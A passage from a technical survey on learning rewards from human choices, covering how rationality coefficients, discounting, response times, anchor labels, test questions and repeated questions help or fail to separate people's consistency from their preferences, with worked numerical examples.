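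Once we restrict the planners, two explanations within the restricted family often predict different behaviour. For example, if the larger prize is moved next to the junction, a person who cannot see far ahead will take it, but a person who prefers the smaller prize will not. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning about biases from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will make this possible.

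### A coefficient that changes with the situation

Requiring every coefficient to be positive settles which of two options a person prefers, but not how strongly they prefer it if the coefficient can vary. Consider a task with one decision. In state $s$, the person chooses between $a$ and $b$, and their log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(b\mid s)}=\beta(s)\,[r(s,a)-r(s,b)].$$

Now choose any positive number $c(s)$ for each state, multiply the coefficient by it and divide the rewards by it:

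$$\beta(s)\,[r(s,a)-r(s,b)]=\big[c(s)\,\beta(s)\big]\left[\frac{r(s,a)}{c(s)}-\frac{r(s,b)}{c(s)}\right].$$

Both models give the same log-odds, so no amount of choice data can distinguish them. The choices still show which option is better in each state and, with three or more options, the relative sizes of the reward gaps within a state. But they do not show how a reward gap in one state compares with a gap in another.

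Suppose a person's log-odds of choosing a tidy kitchen over a messy one are 2, and their log-odds of choosing a tidy workshop over a messy one are 1. A robot has time to tidy only one room. If the person has the same rationality coefficient in both rooms, tidying the kitchen is worth twice as much as tidying the workshop. But if the coefficient is 4 in the kitchen and 1 in the workshop, the reward gaps are 0.5 and 1, so the robot should tidy the workshop.

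With two options in each of $n$ states, the data provide $n$ log-odds. The model has $n$ coefficients and $n$ reward gaps. Because the overall scale is arbitrary, this amounts to $2n-1$ unknowns, which is $n-1$ more than the number of log-odds.

Assuming that some states share a coefficient reduces the shortfall. If the states fall into $m$ groups with one coefficient each, the data are only $m-1$ numbers short. With one group, $\beta$ is constant and only the scale is undetermined.

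Shared features can also help separate rationality from reward. Suppose annotators have different coefficients for pairs of short answers and pairs of long ones, but the same weights on clarity and accuracy. On short pairs, a one-unit advantage in clarity gives log-odds of 3 and a one-unit advantage in accuracy gives 1.5, so clarity matters twice as much. If the same accuracy advantage gives log-odds of only 0.3 on long pairs, the coefficient there must be a fifth as large. This works because the coefficient depends on length and not on which feature differs. If people overlook factual errors in both short and long answers, the learner will still underestimate how much they care about accuracy.

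In a task with several steps, the same reward can influence choices in more than one state. Suppose a corridor has two doors with a prize worth $G$ behind the second, and at each door the person can go on or give up. The prize is the only source of reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The log-odds of going on are $\beta_2G$ at the second door and $0.9\,\beta_1G$ at the first. If we observe log-odds of 2 at the second door and 0.9 at the first, then $\beta_2G=2$ and $\beta_1G=1$, so the person's rationality coefficient is half as large at the first door as at the second.

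This calculation relies on there being no rewards other than the prize. If every action can have its own reward, links between states don't help at all. To see why, choose any positive $\beta(s)$ and any values $V(s)$, and set

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\frac{1}{\beta(s)}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The person's most frequent action in each state then has $Q=V$, so the Bellman equation holds, and the Boltzmann model with these coefficients reproduces the observed policy exactly. In the corridor, for instance, the person might be equally reliable at both doors but dislike walking through the first.

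### What remains open when the coefficient is known

A demonstrator's policy does not fully determine the reward, even if $\beta$ is constant and known to the researcher. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and prove that a Boltzmann policy determines it up to two kinds of change.

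One is *potential shaping*. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replaces the reward by

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Phi$ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in other rooms. Shaping adds 9 to the robot's reward when it enters the kitchen and subtracts 10 if it leaves on the next step. Discounted to the moment of entry, that 10 is worth 9, so the two cancel. In each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it doesn't affect choices.

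The other is *S′-redistribution*, where $S'$ is the next state. It moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, an action might give a reward of 4 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or 2 either way. A person who maximises expected reward would treat these the same, so their behaviour cannot show which is right.

Both changes are harmless while the robot stays in the same environment, because they don't affect how the reward function ranks policies. They can matter elsewhere. If the new coin lands heads 90% of the time, the first version of the action is worth 3.6 and the second is still worth 2. If a robot discounts by 0.5 instead of 0.9, it gains $9-5=4$ from each pointless visit to the kitchen.

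In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the technical name for learning rewards from demonstrations, this makes it hard to reuse a reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same way. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities change at all, two reward functions that explain the demonstrations equally well can be at distance 1. (The result for discounting excludes environments in which actions make no difference to what happens next.)

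Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Suppose people compare pieces of behaviour of any length, including a single step against nothing, by their total discounted reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if $\beta$ is known, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, so demonstrations would add nothing. If the same people never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only the order of the options. If people compare only complete paths from the starting state, their answers cannot rule out some potential shaping.

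Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two feedback sources narrows down the reward function more than using either alone, provided that each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But they find that most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so combining demonstrations with comparisons may not reduce the ambiguity much. It can still help when data are limited.

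If $\beta$ is unknown but constant, the only further ambiguity is the overall scale of the reward, which does not affect which policy is best.

### Wrong coefficients and wrong planners

A researcher may also assume the wrong value for $\beta$. Skalse and Abate prove that, with unlimited data from people who follow the Boltzmann model, the learner still ranks all policies correctly, because the inferred rewards scale up or down to compensate.

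This is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating $\beta$ did serious damage, because they fixed the length of the reward vector, so the rewards could not scale to offset the error, and they gave the learner only five pieces of feedback. In a joint fit, rescaling the rewards cannot offset an error in the ratio $\beta_D/\beta_C$ either.

If we want the correct ranking of all policies, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of its constant coefficient. Skalse and Abate show that it can be wrong about much more if we want only the best policy. It is enough that people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. People whose coefficient varies from state to state meet this condition as long as the coefficient is always positive, so a learner that wrongly assumes a constant coefficient can still find the best policy.

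That guarantee holds only if the learner has information on what people do in every state and the robot can follow the best policy. A learner that uses feature weights to judge new kinds of answers lacks that information. A robot with time to tidy only one room cannot follow the best policy, so it has to compare reward gaps between states, and the constant coefficient makes those gaps wrong.

Skalse and Abate find no such tolerance for mistakes about discounting. Suppose a person discounts by 0.9 and doesn't care whether they visit a room, which they must leave after one step. A learner that assumes 0.91 could explain this with a reward of 910 for entering and −1,000 for leaving, since $910-0.91\times1{,}000=0$. A robot that uses these rewards with the person's real discount factor gains $910-900=10$ from each pointless visit. Larger rewards in the same ratio would fit equally well, so the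 gain could be any size.

They prove that the same problem arises for the transition model, which describes where each action leads. However small the mistake in that model, they cannot guarantee that the learned reward is within a distance of 0.5 from the true reward, which is roughly how far apart two unrelated reward functions are. This holds for both perfect and Boltzmann planners.

These are worst cases. A learner that favors rewards of small magnitude would not infer 910 and −1,000 when zero fits just as well. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, learners that assumed the wrong strength of a bias often still did better than those that used the Boltzmann model. The theorems show that a nearly correct model of people does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, but they do not measure the typical error.

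A similar caution applies to a related theorem about small errors in the observed policy. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, so a slight error in estimating their behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate note that their proof concerns people who hardly care either way, and that requiring rewards to have a minimum size could exclude such cases.

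Knowing how a person discounts is not always enough to separate their rationality from their reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who divide a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$, a form of hyperbolic discounting. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of $30$. Before joining, the whole plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so they would rather go home. A naive person joins and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned.

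The paper proves that none of these people's noisy choices reveal enough about the reward to guarantee the right policy for a robot that discounts exponentially. This holds in nearly every environment whenever the robot and the person discount the next step differently, even if the learner knows the person's type, coefficient and discount function. The learner could still predict what the person would do in the same environment, but accurately predicting that someone will go home isn't enough to help them exercise when they want that help.

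### Watching people with different horizons

Several demonstrators can settle some of what one leaves open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a version of the Boltzmann model in which people also value keeping their choices varied. They assume that the learner knows $\beta$, and that the reward depends on the state and action only. For one person, they show that any value function $v$ is possible, because the reward

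$$r(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

always explains the policy. One number per state therefore stays open. What the learner cannot tell is whether an action is attractive because of its immediate reward or because of where it leads.

Choices from two people with the same reward but different discount factors can distinguish rewards that one person's choices can't. Suppose one option gives a reward of $x$ now, another gives $y$ one step later, and both people have $\beta=1$. Someone with $\gamma=0.5$ has log-odds of $0.5y-x$ for waiting, and someone with $\gamma=0.9$ has $0.9y-x$. If we observe log-odds of −1 for the first person and 0.6 for the second, the only solution is $x=3$ and $y=4$. If we observed only the first person, any value of $y$ would fit as long as $x=0.5y+1$.

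Cao and colleagues prove that two people are enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant, if their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into one that a computer can check. They build a matrix from the two transition models and discount factors, and the reward is identifiable exactly when the matrix has rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The required rank is one less than the $2|S|$ unknown numbers in the two value functions because no behaviour can reveal the added constant.

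Some environments fail this test with any number of people. Rolland and colleagues show that if the weather changes independently of everything else, including people's actions, the reward is never fully identifiable. A bonus for sunny days, for example, affects no one's choices, and a robot that cannot change the weather doesn't need to know about it. Restricting the reward to a few known features can also make it identifiable when it otherwise would not be.

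These results assume that everyone has the same reward and that the learner knows each person's rationality coefficient and discount factor. In the example, if the more patient person had $\beta=2$ instead of 1, the same choices would imply $x=2.625$ and $y=3.25$. The example's two log-odds are too few to estimate the relative coefficients as well, but many states and actions may provide enough equations.

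### When people differ in taste as well as consistency

Economists have debated what happens without a shared reward. Let person $n$ have weights $\theta_n$ and coefficient $\beta_n$. Their log-odds for a pair of options are

$$b_n\cdot\Delta\phi,\qquad b_n=\beta_n\theta_n,$$

so choices reveal only the product $b_n$. If one traveller has $b=(2,2)$ for comfort and punctuality and another has $(1,1)$, the first may choose more consistently or may care twice as much about both. Economists call differences in $\beta_n$ *scale heterogeneity* and differences in $\theta_n$ *taste heterogeneity*.

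The standard *mixed logit* model describes how $b_n$ varies across a population. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, argue that some economists were wrong to treat the better fit from adding a separate random scale as evidence that people differ in consistency. They accept that people do differ in consistency, but point out that the models with and without the separate scale are only different ways of writing a distribution for the same product, $b_n$. For instance, multiplying a bell-shaped distribution of tastes by a random scale gives a distribution with longer tails, which may fit better even if everyone is equally consistent.

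One might hope to find scale differences by looking for weights that rise and fall together, because a more consistent person has larger values of $b$ for every feature. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain why this does not work either. If all weights are positive and consistency is unrelated to taste, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\log b_1,\log b_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\log\beta)+\mathrm{Cov}(\log\theta_1,\log\theta_2).$$

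Travellers with heavy luggage may care more about both comfort and punctuality, which makes the last term positive. If that term is 0.1 and the variance of $\log\beta$ is 0.2, the observed covariance is 0.3. A model that assumes the two tastes are unrelated will attribute all 0.3 to differences in consistency.

Hess and Train show that a mixed logit model can represent correlation from both scale and related tastes if it lets all the weights be correlated. The *generalised multinomial logit* model, which has an explicit random scale, is a restricted version of that model. In its usual form, it allows correlation only from scale, so its scale parameter absorbs any other correlation. None of the models they examine, including those that sort people into classes, can separate the two sources.

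This is consistent with the earlier model, in which annotators share one reward and have personal coefficients. The shared reward makes their relative coefficients identifiable, as in the rank-one table. But we cannot conclude from proportional values of $b_n$ that the reward is shared, because some annotators may care more about everything.

A joint fit doesn't need to distinguish whether the traveller with $b=(2,2)$ chooses more carefully or cares more strongly. In both cases, their choices carry more information about the trade-off between comfort and punctuality, so the extra weight they get in the fit is appropriate. The distinction does matter to a developer who wants to add up the benefits to different people, because someone who cares twice as much about everything arguably has more at stake than someone who only chooses more carefully.

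## What additional data can separate rationality from reward?

Response times can provide information that choices alone cannot. For example, a traveller who deliberates over two similar journeys can choose as consistently as one who decides quickly between two very different ones. Researchers can also ask people to judge single answers against a fixed standard, test them on questions with known answers, or ask them the same question twice.

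### Time as evidence of caution

Psychologists explain response times with the *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a choice between two options as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The evidence starts at zero and changes at an average rate $\mu$, the *drift*, plus random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time. The person picks the upper option if the evidence reaches a barrier at $+a$ first, and the lower option if it reaches $-a$ first. The choice probability and the mean time $T$ are

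$$P(\text{upper})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\mu}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{a}{\mu}\tanh(a\mu).$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* that the barrier $a$ represents caution. A person with a high barrier waits for more evidence, so they choose more slowly and more consistently. If we ignore response times, the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with log-odds of $2a\mu$. If the drift $\mu$ equals the reward gap, the rationality coefficient is $\beta=2a$.

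Suppose one person has $a=1$ and $\mu=1$, and another has $a=2$ and $\mu=0.5$. Both choose the better option 88% of the time, but the first takes 0.76 time units on average and the second takes 3.05. To recover the barrier and the drift, let $c$ be 1 when the person picks the upper option and −1 otherwise. The average of $c$ is $\tanh(a\mu)$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}=\frac{\mu}{a}.$$

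This ratio is 1 for the first person and 0.25 for the second. Half the log-odds, $a\mu$, is 1 for both. Multiplying the ratio by $a\mu$ gives $\mu^2$, and dividing $a\mu$ by the ratio gives $a^2$.

In the previous section, a robot had time to tidy either a kitchen or a workshop, and the person's log-odds of choosing the tidy version were 2 for the kitchen and 1 for the workshop. If the person takes 0.76 time units to choose in the kitchen and 0.92 in the workshop, the barrier is 1 in both rooms and the kitchen matters twice as much as the workshop. If they take 3.05 in the kitchen and 0.23 in the workshop, the barriers are 2 and 0.5, and the workshop matters twice as much as the kitchen.

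This conclusion assumes that equal reward gaps produce equal drifts. If the drift is instead $k$ times the reward gap $\Delta r$, where $k$ is the person's sensitivity, then $\beta=2ak$. Response times identify the person's caution $a$ and the product $k\,\Delta r$, but not $k$ and $\Delta r$ separately, so they can't distinguish high sensitivity from a strong preference.

That limit matters in the earlier example of annotators who value clarity and accuracy equally but choose the better answer 95% of the time on clarity and 57% on accuracy. If they rush factual pairs, the drift might be 1 throughout, with barriers of 1.5 for clarity and 0.15 for accuracy. They would then answer factual pairs about 60 times faster than clarity pairs, and a learner could recover the equal weights. If factual errors are instead hard to see, the barrier is the same for both kinds of pair and the drift on factual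 pairs is a tenth as large. The annotators then take longer on factual pairs, and the learner still concludes that accuracy matters a tenth as much as clarity.

### What times add to choices

Response times help to measure strong preferences even when the barrier is known. The table shows how much information one answer provides about the drift when $a=1$. The formulas come from Li and colleagues, and the column for choices alone uses the Fisher information from the first section, with $\beta=2$.

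| Drift | Chance of picking the upper option | Choice only | Choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

A shopper who skips almost every product reveals little by skipping one more, but a very quick skip suggests a strong dislike.

Li and colleagues tested this with data from three experiments on food choices, with 42, 31 and 39 participants. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated that person's answers. The learner had a fixed amount of the person's time to find their favourite option. In all three data sets, it made fewer mistakes using both choices and response times than using choices alone.

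In the first data set, the fitted barriers ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. If everyone were equally sensitive, differences in caution alone would make the most cautious participant's $\beta$ about 3.5 times the least cautious participant's. But the learner didn't need to separate caution from preference, because $\mu/a$ ranks one person's options in the same order as $\mu$. The experiment therefore shows that response times help find a person's favourite option, but not that they recover rationality coefficients. The simulated people also followed the drift-diffusion model exactly.

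The estimator of Li and colleagues averages choices and times for each pair, so its accuracy guarantee requires many answers to the same pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, remove this requirement. They first make rough estimates of the reward gap, $\tilde r(X)$, and the mean time, $t(X)$, for each pair $X$. With $a=1$, they then choose the reward gap $r$ that minimises

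$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(c-(T-t(X))\,\tilde r(X)-r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

The last term predicts the choice, since the average of $c$ is $r(X)$ times the mean time. The middle term corrects for unusually fast or slow answers, so small errors in the rough estimates have almost no effect on the final estimate.

For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the variance of their estimate grows only linearly. In a simulation with 2,000 pairs and a barrier of $a=1.5$, choices alone gave a squared error of 18.4 and a regret of 0.381, while their method gave 9.8 and 0.312. A simpler method that used response times without the correction had a squared error of 12.3 but almost the same regret, 0.315. The correction improved the estimated sizes of the rewards much more than the decisions based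 on them. Sawarni and colleagues also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a large set of images generated from text prompts, but simulated both the choices and the times. If the barrier is unknown, the method recovers only $r/a$.

In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) fitted a model to people's choices and response times. Their loss for one comparison is $\tfrac12 T g^2-c\,g$, where $T$ is the response time, $c$ is the choice and $g$ is the model's prediction of $\mu/a$. Averaged over many answers, the loss is lowest when $g$ equals the mean choice divided by the mean response time. They tested the model on an experiment in which people chose between sooner and later rewards. Fitted to 100 of a person's choices, it predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%.

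Adding response times to choice data improved predictions of people's choices and produced discount factors that made people look more patient. Echenique and colleagues (2025) consider these discount factors more credible because the predictions improved. Better prediction is reasonable evidence but not proof, since Shah and colleagues' planner predicted behaviour well with a useless reward.

### Using only the order of the times

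The drift-diffusion formulas may be wrong for a given task even if people do answer faster when they have strong preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies only on this weaker assumption about speed. It groups comparisons, such as all those by one annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward function to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps.

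Suppose an annotator makes one fast choice and one slow choice, and the model puts the reward gaps at $s_1$ and $s_2$, each measured from the rejected option to the chosen one. The probability of the observed ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary tie, which must rank last. This makes the probability higher when the gaps are positive, meaning that the model's rewards match the annotator's choices. If the gaps are 2 for the fast choice and 1 for the slow one, the probability is 0.49, and swapping them lowers it to 0.22. The Bradley–Terry model gives 0.64 in both cases because it doesn't use response times.

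In simulations, this method matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the information in those times. But the response times were also simulated, and the test on language models inferred strong preferences from agreement between annotators, not from response times.

ResponseRank helps identify the relative sizes of reward gaps. Ranking within groups keeps an annotator's preferences from looking weak just because that annotator is slow. The method does not estimate how cautious or sensitive each annotator is, and its loss function has no annotator-specific coefficient.

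### Averaging people who want different things

When annotators disagree, their choices show how many prefer each option but may not show which option is better on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 0.5, 20% prefer B by 3, and everyone has a barrier of 1. People then choose A 58.5% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry fit estimates that A is better by 0.17, but B is actually better by 0.2 on average. Response times can reveal this because the people who strongly prefer B take about 0.33 time units to choose, compared with 0.92 for the others.

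Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the average drift even if each anonymous annotator answers only once. They derive a weight $w_a(T)$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,w_a(T)\mid\mu\big]=\mu$$

for every drift $\mu$. The average of $c\,w_a(T)$ over all annotators is then an unbiased estimate of the average preference. When $a=1$, the weight is about 4.0 for an answer given after 0.2 time units, 1.0 after 0.5 and 0.16 after 1. A quick vote for B can therefore outweigh several slow votes for A.

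To estimate an unknown barrier, they use the formula

$$\hat a=-\frac{\log\big(\text{average of }e^{-\lambda T}\big)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

with a large $\lambda$, and then refine it to reduce its bias. In tests on simulated data and on the experiment with sooner and later rewards, the method did about as well as one that already knew the barrier. The choice-only method had a bias that more data did not remove.

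The result requires everybody to have the same barrier, which Echenique and colleagues (2026) equate with a common temperature in the Bradley–Terry model. It therefore covers people who have different rewards but the same temperature, the opposite of the case in the section on annotators, where people shared a reward and differed in their coefficients. The average drift also gives more weight to people who are more sensitive, so it can differ from the average reward gap. Someone who is twice as sensitive has twice the drift for the same gap, so their preferences count double.

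### Reading, distraction and missing timestamps

A response time includes *non-decision time*, the time the person needs to take in the question. Li and colleagues found that ignoring this time made little difference in the experiments with food. Sawarni and colleagues prove that a small error in a constant non-decision time has little effect on their estimate.

A delay causes a larger error in the 2026 method's barrier estimate. If everyone spends time $t_0$ reading, the formula for $\hat a$ gains an extra term, $t_0\sqrt{\lambda/2}$, which grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases. Echenique and colleagues (2026) discuss how to adjust for the delay.

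This adjustment is hard for text comparisons because non-decision time may depend on the text itself, as Sawarni and colleagues note. An annotator might spend three minutes reading two long answers and five seconds choosing between them. Unless the learner subtracts the reading time, preferences between long answers will look weaker than those between short ones. An annotator who spends ten minutes checking a drug dose can also end up with a very strong preference, but a learner that assumes a common barrier will treat the delay as a sign of indifference.

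Distraction causes a similar problem, because a response delayed by a coffee break looks like a close decision. Li and colleagues warn that crowd workers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times. ResponseRank limits the effect of these delays by using only the order of the times. It also lets researchers group comparisons by text complexity.

Careless clicking may be worse than distraction. In the 2026 method, a random click after 0.2 time units gets about 26 times the weight of a considered answer after 1 time unit. When $\lambda$ is large, the formula for the barrier also depends mostly on the fastest answers, which are the most likely to be careless.

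Standard preference data sets for language models do not yet include response times, according to Echenique and colleagues (2026). Recording them would take little effort, although Li and colleagues recommend asking for consent and warn of bias against people who respond slowly. The method of Kaufmann and colleagues can combine data with and without response times, because its loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss when a comparison has no response time.

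None of these methods needs questions with known answers, so researchers can use them on the task they care about. But the assumptions about speed must also hold for that task, and they are more plausible for snacks and images than for long answers.

### Two anchors for each answer

Another approach is to model how much people's judgements of an answer vary. A *Gaussian reward model* gives each answer $y$ to a prompt a mean reward $r(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$. The probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

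$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The standard deviation plays the role of an inverse rationality coefficient, since a larger $s$ makes choices less predictable.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone do not determine this model's means and standard deviations. The predicted preferences stay the same if a constant is added to every mean, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number. For example, the model predicts that 76% of people will prefer the first answer whether the means are 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, or 3 and 0 with standard deviations of 3.

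People compare answers to the same prompt, so we can choose a different constant and multiplier for each prompt without changing any comparison. This is more freedom than the usual choice of one zero point and scale of reward for all prompts. It creates the same problem as in the previous section, where a coefficient that varied between states hid the relative sizes of the reward gaps.

Fang and colleagues resolve it by adding two *anchor labels*, which record whether an answer's quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. In effect, each answer is rated bad, normal or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

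$$r=\tau_1+s z_1=\tau_2+s z_2,\qquad s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}.$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, then $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so the standard deviation is $s=2$ and the mean is $r=1$. If the first figure were 97.7%, $z_1$ would be 2, and the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be 1. A single threshold would give only one equation for the two unknowns, $r$ and $s$.

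The method trains one model on both comparisons and anchor labels. In a simulation, it recovered both means and variances, while models trained only on comparisons did not. Fang and colleagues then tested it on four data sets with frequent disagreement: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. It predicted preferences better than the competing reward models, and its learned reward gave better results when used to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers.

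However, the anchor labels in these experiments came from existing reward models and language-model judges, so some of the improvement may reflect those systems' knowledge of good answers rather than a better separation of mean and variance. If such a system always gives the same answer the same score, its labels don't show how much people disagree. The fitted standard deviation may then partly measure how hard the scores are to predict.

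With human labels, two anchors would determine the zero point and scale of reward across prompts, as well as the spread of judgements about each answer. They would not be enough to tell whether that spread comes from carelessness or from differences in taste. The method requires an extra rating for some answers. It can work on open-ended tasks because it does not need a correct answer. However, people have to mean the same thing by "good" for a poem as for a proof.

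### Questions with known answers

Neither response times nor anchors identify a person's sensitivity $k$. To estimate it, a researcher needs to know some reward gaps in advance. Echenique and colleagues (2025) explain that psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model for tasks where they could measure the strength of a stimulus objectively. For preferences, researchers often ask people to rate the options first and use those ratings instead.

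In one of the experiments that Li and colleagues used, 39 participants rated snacks from −10 to 10 and then chose between pairs of them. Li and colleagues assumed that each participant's drift was $k$ times the difference in ratings, and estimated $k$ and $a$ for each participant from their choices and response times. If someone's drift is 0.5 when the ratings differ by 1, then $k=0.5$, and a drift of 0.25 on a pair of unrated snacks would suggest a difference of half a rating point.

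The estimated $k$ can differ between people with the same preferences, because someone who uses the whole rating scale gets a lower $k$ than someone who gives only moderate ratings. Collecting ratings also takes extra time, which Echenique and colleagues (2025) want to avoid by estimating preferences from choices and response times.

Ghosal and colleagues obtained known reward gaps by telling people which reward to pursue. Ordinary test questions provide less information, since a correct answer shows which option has the higher reward but not by how much. These questions can still determine the sign of each annotator's coefficient and, if several annotators answer the same questions, the ratios between coefficients.

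Test questions can also measure whether people notice a quality separately from how much they care about it. Take the earlier case of annotators who check few factual pairs and guess on the rest. A researcher can plant errors in some answers and ask the annotators to find them. If they find 16% and prefer the more accurate answer in 57.2% of factual pairs, their probability $p$ of preferring it after noticing an error satisfies

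$$0.16\,p+0.84\times0.5=0.572,$$

so $p=0.95$. They care about accuracy as much as their choices suggest they care about clarity, but they usually miss the errors. This calculation separates a lack of perception from a lack of concern, which response times could not do.

The researcher must pay for the test questions and for someone to verify the answers. The result transfers to other tasks only if people are about as good at noticing errors there. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and people may look harder when they know it is a test. The method also has no obvious equivalent for judgements of tone or humour, where no one can plant an error that everybody would recognise.

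### Asking the same question again

Asking people the same question twice can separate inconsistency within each person from disagreement between people, even if the question has no correct answer. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer A to B. They may all have the same mild preference and choose A 73% of the time, or 73% of them may always choose A and the rest always choose B. If each person answers once, the data look the same in both cases. If each person answers twice, about 61% give the same answer both times in the first case, and 100% do in the second.

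Asking one person the same question repeatedly does not separate $\beta$ from the reward gap, because the answers only measure their product more precisely. Recording how long each answer takes would also identify the barrier, but not the sensitivity.

Repetition also requires many answers to give a precise estimate. In another experiment that Li and colleagues used, 31 participants each compared 17 snacks with a reference snack, ten times per snack. Even with ten answers, if someone chooses the same snack eight times, the estimated log-odds of that choice are 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.8. If they choose it all ten times, the estimated log-odds are infinite. Some estimators then substitute a probability of 95%, which makes the log-odds 2.94 however strong the preference is.

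The ten answers may not be independent either. People who remember what they said before may repeat it to be consistent, which makes them look more reliable than they are. To reduce this effect, a researcher can leave a long gap between repetitions or change the order of the options, but neither will reveal a bias toward length, because an annotator with that bias will choose the longer answer every time.

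## Do richer models improve the combined reward estimate?

Someone who makes the same mistake every time produces very consistent data. A richer model can treat that consistency as evidence of skill and give the person's feedback more weight, which makes the combined reward estimate worse.

Suppose a car's reward depends on speed and smoothness. We set the weight on speed to 1 to fix the scale, and the true weight on smoothness is also 1. Comparisons estimate it without bias. Demonstrators steer from a keyboard and can't drive smoothly, so their driving implies a weight of $1+b$, where $b$ is negative. If the two sources provide information $I_C$ and $I_D$ about smoothness, the joint estimate is roughly

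$$\hat\theta=1+\frac{I_D}{I_C+I_D}\,b.$$

With equal information, the estimate is off by $0.5b$. If the demonstrators drive so consistently that the fit gives them three times the coefficient, the information ratio becomes 9 to 1, because information from close choices grows with $\beta^2$, and the error becomes $0.9b$. If the driving implies that nobody cares about smoothness, $b$ is −1 and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

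Fitting comparisons together with the demonstrations may do little to expose the mistake. Suppose the demonstrations alone give coefficients of (3, 0) for speed and smoothness, the comparisons alone give (1, 1), and all four numbers are equally precise. The best joint fit still gives demonstrations a rationality coefficient 2.7 times that of comparisons, and the weight on smoothness is only 0.11 relative to speed. With ten times as many comparisons, the ratio drops to 1.8 and the smoothness weight rises to 0.65.

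A rationality coefficient fitted without known rewards measures how consistent a demonstrator's choices are, whereas calibrating it on known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did, measures how correct they are. Suppose a demonstrator faces four decisions, each between two options whose rewards differ by 1, and always gets the same three right and the fourth wrong. If the researcher knows the rewards, the best-fitting coefficient is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If not, a flexible reward function can assign the higher reward to the chosen option in all four decisions, and only the prior stops the fitted coefficient from growing without limit.

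Better weights help when errors are purely random. If the smoothness estimate has a variance of 1 from comparisons and 1/9 from demonstrations, a simple average of the two estimates has a variance of 0.28. Weighting them by their information reduces this to 0.10.

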